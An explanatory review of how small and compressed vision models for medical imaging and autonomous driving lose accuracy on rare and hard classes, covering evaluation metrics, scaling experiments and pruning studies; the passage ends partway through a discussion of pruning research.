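# Loss of Rare-Class Performance in Small Vision Models for Medical Imaging and Autonomous Driving

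## Small vision models, rare classes and why averages miss them

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns numbers describing what is in it. Hospitals use such models to screen X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, and carmakers use them to locate other road users. These models are often small because they run on small computers. A small model can match a large one on most images but do badly on the few that show a rare disease or an uncommon vehicle. These failures barely affect the usual summary scores.

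The two main kinds of model are image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier scores the whole image for each class on its list. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so a chest X-ray classifier usually gives each finding its own score between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a finding counts as positive. The simplest case is tuberculosis screening, where the software described in the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) returns one abnormality score per X-ray. An object detector also locates objects, returning a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the true object closely enough.

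### Why clinics and cars use small models

Some countries with a heavy burden of tuberculosis have as few as one radiologist per million people, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, so programmes there pair portable X-ray machines with software that reads the images. The software cannot always run on a remote server, according to a guide from the Stop TB Partnership, which helps countries buy this equipment. Each X-ray file is 10 to 30 megabytes, so uploading it needs a steady internet connection, and sending patients' images away raises privacy problems. The guide's offline options are a box of about 1 kg that needs mains power, or a laptop of just under 2 kg with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a battery that lasts up to ten hours. A network used offline has to be small enough to run on one of these devices.

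Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, a review of the field, add delay to the list of problems. In robot-assisted surgery or bedside ultrasound, a few hundred milliseconds can spoil the work or endanger the patient, and no internet link can guarantee a shorter delay. They also point out that deleting the name from a scan does not make it anonymous, since researchers have matched brain scans to people's faces with up to 83% accuracy. Networks that avoid these problems by running on the device can be tiny. The eye-scan classifier in *Edge-Deployable Lightweight Deep Learning for Hypertensive Retinopathy Grading from En-Face OCT* takes up 3.83 megabytes and runs in under 4 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board, but its validation accuracy was only about 50 to 62%.

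Cars have even less time. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers 5.3 metres during a 200-millisecond delay (Karjol and Hanna, 2026, *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*). Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, modelled whether vehicles in New York City could send the computation to a data centre, allowing 100 milliseconds for an immediate reaction. Each car would need roughly 100 megabits per second to upload raw sensor data, but a 5G user can expect 10 to 50. Even on a perfect connection, the largest driving models miss the deadline because they take about 114 milliseconds to produce their output on 2025 hardware, though Parsa, Han and Choi expect this to fall below 100 around 2027. Putting enough hardware in every car to run such a model costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year, and in a private car it would sit unused about 95% of the time, while the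 car is parked.

The robotaxi company Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones because the large models are too big to run on the vehicle in real time, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Vision-language models, which combine image input with text, are slower still. Waymo uses them for slow reasoning alongside a fast system that controls the car, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) compared a detector with a vision-language model on the same workstation processor. The detector, with 27.6 million parameters, processed 36 frames per second using 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The vision-language model, with 33 billion parameters, took about 14 seconds per frame and used 45 gigabytes. A car at 60 miles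 per hour travels about 375 metres in 14 seconds.

A vision model is small if it has few enough parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), or needs few enough arithmetic operations, to run on the limited hardware available. No fixed parameter count separates small models from larger ones. The detector YOLOv8-S, with 11.2 million parameters, is small compared with YOLOv8-L, which has 43.7 million. Nguyen and Hy list a network for outlining structures in medical images that has 27,000 parameters.

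### Four ways to get a small model

**A small architecture.** Engineers can design the network to be small from the start. Most vision networks are built from convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. An ordinary filter combines neighbouring positions and different channels (the network's separate feature maps) in one step, while the MobileNet family does this in two. For filters 3 pixels wide with 256 channels in and out, the ordinary version needs 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications per position, and the two-step version needs 3 × 3 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 67,840, nearly nine times fewer. Fewer operations do not guarantee the same gain in speed, since phones often spend more time moving data than multiplying. In Nguyen and Hy's comparison, a network with 2.1 million parameters took 0.79 milliseconds on an iPhone, and one with 2.3 million took 7.3 milliseconds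 on the same phone.

The other three methods are forms of compression: they start from a large trained network and end with a cheaper one.

**Pruning** sets weights to zero. The common method, magnitude pruning, ranks all the weights by absolute value and removes the smallest until it reaches a chosen sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. Other methods remove whole channels. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), a survey of these techniques, reports that pruning saves time and energy only where the hardware and software can run the pruned network efficiently. For example, pruning saves no time or energy on a processor that still multiplies by every zero.

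**Quantization** uses fewer bits for each number a network stores and computes with. INT8, the usual choice for devices, replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which cuts memory to a quarter but introduces rounding errors. If the weights in a layer run from −1.27 to 1.27, INT8 can represent them in steps of 0.01, so a weight of 0.004 becomes zero. Engineers can quantize a finished network or imitate the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. The second method can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

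**Distillation** trains a small network, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs carry more information than a single label. For a picture of a motorcycle, they might be 90% motorcycle, 9% bicycle and 1% car, from which the student learns that motorcycles resemble bicycles. The student can also learn the teacher's errors this way. Engineers often quantize the student afterwards.

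### Long-tailed data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have few. The name comes from the bar chart of class sizes, which has a few tall bars followed by a long run of short ones. Researchers call the common classes the head and the rare ones the tail.

Medical image collections are naturally imbalanced. In *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for studying this problem, NIH-CXR-LT. They took a public collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and added labels for five rare findings, which they extracted from the radiologists' written reports. In the version that allows several findings per image, the most frequent label, "No Finding", has 44,625 training images, and the rarest, pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the space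 between the lungs), has 88. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts and an imbalance of 507 to 1.

The driving example is BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashboard videos from American roads that Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) published with labelled boxes for ten kinds of object. Karjol and Hanna count about 714,000 cars, 91,000 pedestrians, 7,000 bicycles and 3,000 motorcycles. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) reports fewer cars, 443,160, but almost the same number of motorcycles, 3,002. Both counts give well over a hundred cars for each motorcycle. Trains are rarer still, with 179 labelled.

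Papers differ on how rare a class must be to count as "tail". Holste and colleagues set the cutoff at 100 training images, while Khalid and colleagues, working with a later version of the same X-rays, set it at 500. Tail results from two papers can therefore cover different diseases.

### Recall, average precision and what an average hides

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true cases of a class that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's positive findings that are correct. Both depend on the decision threshold, and when it is lowered, the model finds more cases but also raises more false alarms.

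Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans show a rare disease. A large model finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,990 healthy scans, so it classifies 9,908 scans correctly, an accuracy of 99.08%. A compressed version raises the same 90 false alarms but finds only 2 of the 10 diseased scans, so it classifies 9,902 correctly, an accuracy of 99.02%. Recall has fallen from 80% to 20%, while accuracy has fallen by only 0.06 percentage points. Someone comparing only the accuracy figures would conclude that compression did almost no harm. A program that labeled every scan healthy would have a higher accuracy than either model, at 99.90%.

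Accuracy fails here because every scan has equal weight and nearly all the scans are healthy. Researchers who study rare classes therefore score each class separately, most often with average precision (AP). The calculation sorts the images by the model's score for one class and works down the list, recording precision each time recall goes up:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

$R_k$ and $P_k$ are recall and precision at the k-th threshold. If two scans show the disease and the model ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 when the model has found half the cases and 2/4 when it has found them all, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AP of 1. AP doesn't require choosing a threshold, because it sums over all of them.

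AUROC, an older and more familiar score, also covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, avoided it because it can make a model look far too good when a class is rare. Suppose that, among the 10,000 scans, a model ranks 100 healthy ones above all 10 sick ones and the other 9,890 healthy ones below them. Each sick scan outranks 99% of the healthy scans, so AUROC is 0.99. But a radiologist working down the list would read 100 healthy scans before reaching the first sick one, and AP is about 0.05.

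Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. It weights every class equally, so it is much fairer to rare classes than accuracy is, but it can still hide a large loss in one class. With the 20 classes of NIH-CXR-LT, a disease whose AP falls from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers mAP by only 0.01, and a small gain on a few common findings can cancel that. Sometimes the rarest class is left out of the average entirely. For example, *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* excludes trains from its analysis because there are so few.

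When each class is scored separately, a loss can be reported in points or as a share of the starting score. Karjol and Hanna's detectors, trained on BDD100K, show that this choice can reverse the order of the classes when they are ranked by loss. The scores are AP for a 43.7-million-parameter detector and for an 11.2-million-parameter one trained in the ordinary way.

| Class | Large model | Small model | Loss in AP | Loss as a share of the large model's AP |
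|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.685 | 0.613 | 0.072 | 10.5% |
| Cyclists | 0.522 | 0.453 | 0.069 | 13.2% |
| Motorcyclists | 0.503 | 0.440 | 0.063 | 12.5% |

Pedestrians, by far the most common of the three, lose the most in points and the least in per cent.

Loss is worth measuring both in points and as a relative change. A class that starts at an AP of 0.05 cannot lose 0.07, so a comparison in points will make the classes with the lowest AP look robust. Holste and colleagues therefore used relative change to compare easy diseases with difficult ones. But a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a 50% loss that might be due to one or two test images. For patients, the loss of recall in points is the figure that matters, because a drop of 0.06 means that six more of every hundred people with the disease go undiagnosed, whatever the starting recall.

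### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers and product descriptions often run three claims together. They can be true or false independently, and each needs its own comparison.

**Models of any size usually do worse on rare classes than on common ones.** The rare-class gap is the difference between one model's scores on the two groups. Holste and colleagues measured it in 2022 with an uncompressed ResNet-50, a standard network of about 25 million parameters, on a test set with 30 images of every class. The network was right on 41.9% of images from classes with more than 1,000 training examples and on 1.7% from classes with fewer than 100. Giving rare classes more weight in training narrowed the gap sharply and raised accuracy on the middle group, with 100 to 1,000 examples, above accuracy on the common one. Poor results from a small model on a rare disease are therefore weak evidence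 that its size is the cause, because the large model may have been nearly as bad.

**Small models do worse on rare classes than large models do.** Testing this claim requires comparing the rare-class scores of a small and a large model trained on the same data and tested on the same images. The motorcyclist row in the table is a comparison of this kind, and the small detector scores lower. This is a good reason to be careful with a small model, but it doesn't show whether rarity contributed to the loss, because small models usually score lower on common classes too.

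**Shrinking a model costs rare classes more than common ones.** This is the strongest of the claims and the one that would make averages misleading as a guide to compression. It takes four measurements, the large and the small model on both the common and the rare classes. The extra rare-class loss is then

(large − small on rare classes) − (large − small on common classes),

and a positive number supports the claim. With motorcyclists as the rare class and pedestrians as the common one, the table gives 0.063 − 0.072 = −0.009, so the rare class lost slightly less. In relative terms it is 12.5% − 10.5%, and the rare class lost slightly more. A paper that asserts this claim without saying which scale it used has not yet said anything definite.

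Chance matters more here than for the other claims, because a difference between two differences combines the noise in all four numbers. Pruning and quantization make the comparison easier, since researchers can compare a network with its own compressed copy. A small architecture is a separate network with its own random starting point, and even two networks of the same size can give different results on a class with 55 test images. To account for this, researchers can train several copies of each network and compare the groups. Holste and colleagues trained 30 networks per dataset for their pruning study, and Khalid and colleagues repeated each of theirs three times.

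### Rare, hard and unusual

A rare class has few training examples, while a hard class is one the model often gets wrong, for whatever reason. Many classes are both, but some are only one. Traffic lights are common in BDD100K, with 159,000 in the training set, yet a detector can easily miss a distant one because it covers very few pixels. Conversely, a rare class with a distinctive shape may be easy to learn from a hundred examples.

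Compression could hurt hard classes rather than rare ones, and the remedy depends on which it is. Suppose a small detector loses more accuracy on motorcycles than on cars. Motorcycles are rare in the data, but they are also thinner than cars and often partly hidden, and a network with less capacity might struggle with thin, hidden objects however many it had in training. More motorcycle pictures would help if the cause is rarity, but might do little if the cause is difficulty. One way to tell is to check across many classes whether the drop in accuracy follows the number of training examples. A cleaner way is to delete some of the examples of a single class and retrain, which makes the class rarer without changing anything else about it.

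Common classes also include unusual examples. Waymo gives the case of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. "Vehicle" is the most common class a driving model has, and a detector that draws a perfect box with that label gets full credit under any per-class score. Yet even if the lanes around the fire are clear, the right response may be to turn around.

Lighting is a milder and more measurable example of the problem. Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 daytime images and another on 30,000 images picked at random from their collection, with the same classes in both. The daytime detector scored an AP of 30.6 (out of 100) on daytime images and 23.6 on images from other hours. The detector trained on the random sample scored 29.5 and 26.0. The gap fell from 7.0 points to 3.5, which suggests that about half of it came from the lack of training images from other hours and the rest from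 the difficulty of detecting objects in the dark.

Per-class scores don't show any of this, because they combine results for cars at night with results for cars at noon. Finding the loss requires labels for conditions as well as objects. BDD100K has labels for weather, type of scene and time of day, so researchers can test a small detector at night or in snow, but it has no label for whether a car is on fire.

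## What a network gives up when it is built small

In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks of between 22,000 and 19.8 million parameters on the same images and measured their performance on each class. The smallest networks did far worse than the largest on classes that are hard to recognise, but only somewhat worse on easy ones. Alnemari and colleagues expect small networks to do similarly badly on rare diseases and unusual road scenes, but none of the classes they tested was rare.

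### Ninety networks on one dataset

The networks classify images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes, including boys, girls, maple trees and leopards. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. The experiment used two architectures. One was a plain convolutional network in eight sizes, up to 4.7 million parameters. The other was MobileNetV2, a design for phones, in ten sizes from 214,000 to 19.8 million parameters. Within each architecture, only the width (the number of channels per layer) changed. Five training runs per size, each from a different random start, produced 90 networks.

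The plain network's average accuracy rose from 41.7% at the smallest size to 75.3% at the largest. Its error rate fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.156}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so halving the parameters raises the error by about 11%, for example from 25% to 28%. MobileNetV2 improved more slowly and then leveled off, gaining only 0.14 points between 9.0 and 19.8 million parameters. Its largest version reached 70.2%, which was lower than the accuracy of a plain network with 1.2 million parameters.

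All 90 networks started from random weights, which is a handicap. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026), MobileNetV3-Small reached 82.4% on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on another image collection. That figure is only average accuracy, but it suggests that a pretrained small network might lose less on hard classes than these 90 did.

### How unequal the classes are

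To summarise 100 class accuracies in one number, Alnemari and colleagues borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{a}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$, $n$ is the number of classes and $\bar{a}$ is the mean accuracy. $G$ is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. Two classes with accuracies of 90% and 30% give a $G$ of 0.25, and two with 88% and 62% give about 0.09.

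The inequality coefficient was 0.26 for the smallest plain network and 0.09 for the largest. With only 100 test images per class, chance alone would produce about 0.067 at the smallest size and 0.032 at the largest if all classes were equally difficult, so most of the inequality is real at both sizes. As the network grew, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 52.6% on the five hardest classes and from 78.3% to 94.0% on the five easiest. The consistently hard classes come in pairs that look alike, such as boy and girl, maple and oak, or leopard and tiger.

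Whether these figures show that small networks do disproportionately worse on the hard classes depends on the measure, as it did with the driving detectors. The error rates are the same results subtracted from 100%.

| Plain network | 22,000 parameters | 4.7 million parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five easiest classes | 78.3% | 94.0% | 15.7 points higher |
| Accuracy, five hardest classes | 10.2% | 52.6% | 42.4 points higher |
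| Error, five easiest classes | 21.7% | 6.0% | 3.6 times lower |
| Error, five hardest classes | 89.8% | 47.4% | 1.9 times lower |

Building the network small lowers performance on the hard classes by 26.7 points more than on the easy ones. But the larger network removes a greater share of the errors on the easiest classes (72%) than on the hardest (47%).

The Gini coefficient has the same weakness, since it divides by mean accuracy. Before that division, the average gap between two classes picked at random is 21 percentage points in the smallest network and 13 in the largest. The gap is 1.6 times as large in the smallest network, while the coefficient is three times as large. Computing the coefficient on error rates would divide the same gaps by mean error and give about 0.18 for the smallest network and 0.27 for the largest, so inequality would appear to grow with size. Percentage points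 are still the better guide to harm, and by that measure the hard classes lose far more.

### Which images go wrong

Two networks can also differ in which images they misclassify. Alnemari and colleagues measured the overlap in errors by dividing the number of images both networks got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap between the smallest and largest plain networks was 0.35.

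Of the 10,000 test images, the smallest network gets about 5,830 wrong and the largest 2,470. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would share about 1,440 images by chance, an overlap of 0.21. If the smallest network failed on every image that the largest one failed on, they would share all 2,470, an overlap of 0.42. The measured overlap of 0.35 corresponds to about 2,150 shared errors.

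Alnemari and colleagues conclude that making a network smaller changes which inputs it gets wrong, not just how many. This is true in a weaker sense than it sounds. The small network fails on 87% of the images that the large one gets wrong, and gets only the other 13%, about 320 images, right. Chance could explain much of that 13%. When two copies of the smallest network were trained from different random starts, their errors had an overlap of 0.70, which means that each copy gets right about 17% of the images that the other gets wrong.

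Most of the difference comes from the roughly 3,700 images that only the small network gets wrong. These images don't appear in the large network's list of errors, which is one reason to test a model at the size that will run on the device. Errors were also more similar between two different architectures of similar size than between two very different sizes of the same architecture.

### Whether the small network's confidence is any guide

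If a small network were at least unsure about the images it gets wrong, a clinic could send those to a doctor. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated network. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of predictions grouped by confidence (15 bands in this study), weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

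The smallest networks were the best calibrated. The plain network's calibration error was 0.013 at 22,000 parameters, 0.110 at 1.2 million and 0.082 at 4.7 million. MobileNetV2's error rose from 0.016 at its smallest size to 0.072 at its largest. At 1.2 million parameters, the plain network's average confidence was 83%, but it was right 72% of the time.

Alnemari and colleagues warn against reading much into the smallest network's low calibration error of 0.013. They argue that the error is low because the network's average confidence, 0.425, happens to be close to its accuracy, 41.7%, and that it doesn't show that confidence matches accuracy within each confidence band. That seems too strong, since the score is itself an average of the gaps within bands, and 0.013 leaves little room for big ones. The more serious problem for rare or hard classes is that the calculation pools all the classes.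 A network can be overconfident on a class it nearly always gets wrong and underconfident on an easy one, and the two errors can cancel within a band. The smallest network's confidence did carry some information, averaging 0.57 on correct predictions and 0.32 on wrong ones, so it might still help decide which images a person should check.

### Why hard classes might lose the most

Alnemari and colleagues propose that training gives each class capacity roughly in proportion to how easy that class is to learn, so that rare or ambiguous classes get the least when capacity is limited. They did not test this directly.

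Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, a measure of error, over all the training images. Each image counts once, so the average is

$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of images in class $k$ and $L_k$ is the loss on that class. A small network has room for only so many features, which are patterns such as a leaf's outline or the texture of fur. The value of a feature to the average is the improvement it brings to a class multiplied by that class's share of the images.

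If accuracy stands in for loss to keep the arithmetic simple, a feature's contribution to the average is the accuracy it adds on a class multiplied by that class's share of the images. In CIFAR-100 every class has a 1% share, so a feature that raises accuracy on an easy class by 60 points adds 0.6 points to the average. A feature that helps separate maples from oaks might raise accuracy on each by 5 points and add 0.1. If the network has room for only one of these features, the first lowers the average error more, and the network still confuses maples with oaks. A rare class contributes little because its share is small. In a chest X-ray collection, a feature that raises accuracy by 50 points on a disease found in 0.1% of images adds 0.05 points, while one that raises accuracy by half a point on a finding present in 40% of images adds 0.2.

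Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out this kind of trade-off for a network with a single layer. A layer with $D$ dimensions has $D$ units of capacity to divide among its features, and each feature can use between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when another bit of capacity would be worth the same to every partly represented feature. Features worth more than that get a full unit and features worth less get nothing. For their network the solution is

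$$C_i = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},\ 1\right),\ 0\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$. The number $k$, which must be above 3 here, is higher when features are usually near zero and occasionally large. With $k = 5$ the formula reduces to $2v_i/\lambda - 1$, kept between 0 and 1. Four features with importances 8, 4, 3 and 2 then get these amounts:

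| Importance of the feature | Capacity in a layer with 3 dimensions | Capacity in a layer with 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Removing one dimension costs the most important feature nothing, and the least important one disappears.

The features in this model are independent, but in a real classifier a rare disease may share most of its visual features with a common one, and a small network may keep them for that reason. It is also unclear how abrupt the loss would be. In a related model in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), the best allocation favours the most important features but still gives partial capacity to less important ones. This would mean that performance on rare classes declines gradually as a network shrinks, instead of disappearing at some size.

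### From hard classes to rare ones

Alnemari and colleagues used a dataset with 500 training images for every class, so they measured the loss on hard classes rather than rare ones. Their experiment therefore can't show that a model made small enough for a microcontroller "will sacrifice rare-class performance first", as they write. They list the single balanced dataset as a limitation, along with having changed only width.

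The capacity explanation is a reason to expect the same result for rare classes. It may not hold there, because rare classes suffer from a lack of examples, which more parameters do not supply. A large network can memorise a handful of training images without learning anything that helps on new ones. The uncompressed network that Holste and colleagues trained on chest X-rays already failed on nearly every image from its rarest classes, so a smaller one could do little worse on them.

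### When larger networks do worse

Some experiments suggest that large networks, rather than small ones, fail on minority groups, which are uncommon combinations of features within a class. Most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, for instance, so a network can learn to recognise the water and fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, mention a medical case in which models for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it and did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated.

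Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes on two datasets with misleading cues of this kind. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. They gave images in small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally in training. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%, though their average error was lower.

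One explanation is that a large network can memorise exceptions and a small network cannot memorise many. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 bird photographs have the expected background and 50 do not, and that the bird's shape is harder to read, so a rule based on shape gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong. A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the exceptions. Training tends to favour the solution with less to memorise, which is to use the background and memorise the 50 exceptions, but memorising them does not help on new photographs. If the 50 exceptions are weighted to count as much as the other 950, a small network that relies on the background would have a weighted error of 50%, so it has to use the bird's shape.

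This account correctly predicts when the effect disappears. In simulated data, larger models did better on the worst group once Sagawa and colleagues replaced the misleading cue with noise or made the groups equal in size. They also discarded images from the larger groups until every group matched the smallest. In the bird example that leaves 50 photographs of each kind, so a network that relies on background has 50 exceptions to memorise, and one that relies on shape has only 20. On CelebA, a large network trained this way, on 3.4% of the data, got 15.1% of the worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for the narrow network. The narrow network was therefore safer only when the large one was trained on the full data with extra weights.

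### What the conflicting results have in common

Pham and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained networks with no extra weight for any group, as someone would without knowing which groups existed, and varied depth and width in several families, including MobileNetV2. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds, where a 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one, but stayed level on CelebA. Networks trained from random weights stayed level on every dataset.

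The two results concern different training methods. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training and found that the worst group did badly at every network size, with more than half of its CelebA images misclassified. Accuracy that stays level across sizes can therefore still be poor. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, ordinary training classified 39.5% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, while a method that uses group labels to train on the worst group's loss had reached 84.6% in earlier work.

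Later work mostly supports larger networks, with conditions. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, showed that a large network's poor results on small groups can be repaired after training, either by retraining only its last layer or by moving the decision threshold. After that repair, increasing network size could improve both average and worst-case performance. This suggests that the large networks had learned useful features but classified poorly from them. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, showed mathematically that more parameters always improved predictions for the minority in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, but could make them worse in a plain linear model when the data had little noise.

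*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to settling whether larger networks do better on the worst group. It compares several ways of balancing the classes, such as discarding images from the larger class or showing the smaller class more often, in pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a method that suited the dataset, larger networks usually did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among networks that fitted the training data perfectly. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, greater size made no difference or made results on that group worse. The paper also repeats the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balancing added. On Waterbirds the benefit of size became much clearer, while on CelebA the worst group did better at every size but the trend with size stayed the same.

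| Study | Training | Worst group as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Extra weight for small groups | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Large groups cut down to match the smallest | Better |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | Poor at every size |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, from random weights | Level |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, pretrained | Level or better |
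| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained, suitable class balancing | Usually better |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained, no balancing or the wrong kind | Level or worse |

Size alone does not determine how well a model performs on a minority group. If the training data contains a misleading cue and an engineer simply upweights the examples that contradict it, a small model may do better than a large one. With pretraining and suitable balancing, the large model will usually do better. But the most systematic of these comparisons barely reaches the sizes at issue here, because even 3.4 million parameters is large for a microcontroller.

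### Size and long-tailed data

Rare classes also differ from minority groups, because a rare disease has its own label and need not come with a misleading cue. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, tested directly how network size affects accuracy on rare classes. They made CIFAR-100 long-tailed by removing images until the rarest class had a hundredth as many as the most common, trained ResNets of several sizes on it, and measured accuracy on the fifth of the classes with the fewest images. This accuracy rose with size up to about 20 million parameters and then fell, whereas on balanced data it kept rising. They found the same pattern on two other image collections, and they attribute the fall to overfitting, in which the larger networks memorised the few examples of the rare classes.

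Shrinking a network below roughly 20 million parameters hurts its performance on rare classes, and growing it beyond that size can also hurt it. Nearly every network that could run on a portable X-ray reader or a microcontroller is below that size. The threshold presumably depends on the amount of data and the training recipe.

The same experiments suggest that an architecture's accuracy on balanced data is a poor guide to its accuracy on long-tailed data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a wide range of architectures, including MobileNetV2, on both the balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, and the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of only 0.14. So Alnemari and colleagues' ranking of the plain network above MobileNetV2 is little help in choosing a network for rare diseases.

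One study of model size, *Curv-Tail* (2026), includes very small networks, though it classifies encrypted internet traffic rather than images. The traffic has a long tail of rare types. Going from 0.20 to 0.82 million parameters raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13.4 points on the rare types. A version with 5.53 million parameters added another 7.2 points, and one with 9.46 million did worse. The curve has the same shape as the one for images but peaks at a smaller size, and the steepest losses are at the smallest sizes.

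## How pruning and quantization affect rare classes

Heavy pruning of a trained network reduces performance much more on some classes than on others. It is less clear that those are the rare classes, because most of the experiments used datasets with about the same number of images per class.

### Magnitude pruning, step by step

Magnitude pruning sets a trained network's smallest weights to zero, which immediately lowers accuracy. The engineer then fine-tunes the network, training the remaining weights to make up for the loss while the pruned ones stay at zero. Pruning all at once usually does more damage than pruning in several small steps, so a gradual schedule removes a few per cent of the weights, trains, and repeats until the network reaches the target sparsity.

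Magnitude pruning can rank weights within each layer or across the whole network. For example, one layer might have the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and another 0.2, −0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.02. At 40% sparsity, ranking by layer removes the two weights with the smallest magnitudes from each layer, including 0.4 and −0.3 from the first. Global ranking removes the four smallest overall, which are all in the second layer.

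Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* that a small weight can still be important, so magnitude is only a rough guide to a weight's usefulness. They attribute the success of magnitude pruning to weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight towards zero. A weight that stays large must be helping to reduce the loss, and many others end up so small that removing them changes almost nothing.

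This is one reason to worry about rare classes. Consider a weight that only one class uses, and suppose that 1 would be its best value for that class. The class's images pull the weight towards 1 with a force proportional to their share of the data, $p$, while weight decay of strength $\varepsilon$ pulls it towards 0. The two balance at

$$w = \frac{p}{p + \varepsilon}$$

Good and colleagues trained their larger networks with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$. At that value, the weight settles at 0.995 for a class with 10% of the images, 0.67 for one with 0.1%, and 0.17 for one with 0.01%. Magnitude pruning would remove the rarest class's weight long before the most common class's, although each is equally useful to its own class. Real weights serve many classes at once, which weakens the effect, but ranking by magnitude still does not distinguish useless weights from those that matter for only a few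 images.

### Thirty networks for every setting

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, which they revised in 2021, started most of this research. To separate the effect of pruning from differences due to random starts, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, 90% sparsity cut the average top-1 accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. (Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the highest score is the right one.)

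They then tested each class separately. If pruning affected all classes equally, each would lose about 4 points, so a class that lost 12 would be worse off than average and one that lost 1 would be better off. For each class, a statistical test compared the 30 unpruned networks with the 30 pruned ones to see whether the class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. At 90% sparsity, it had for 637 of the 1,000 classes. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about 50.

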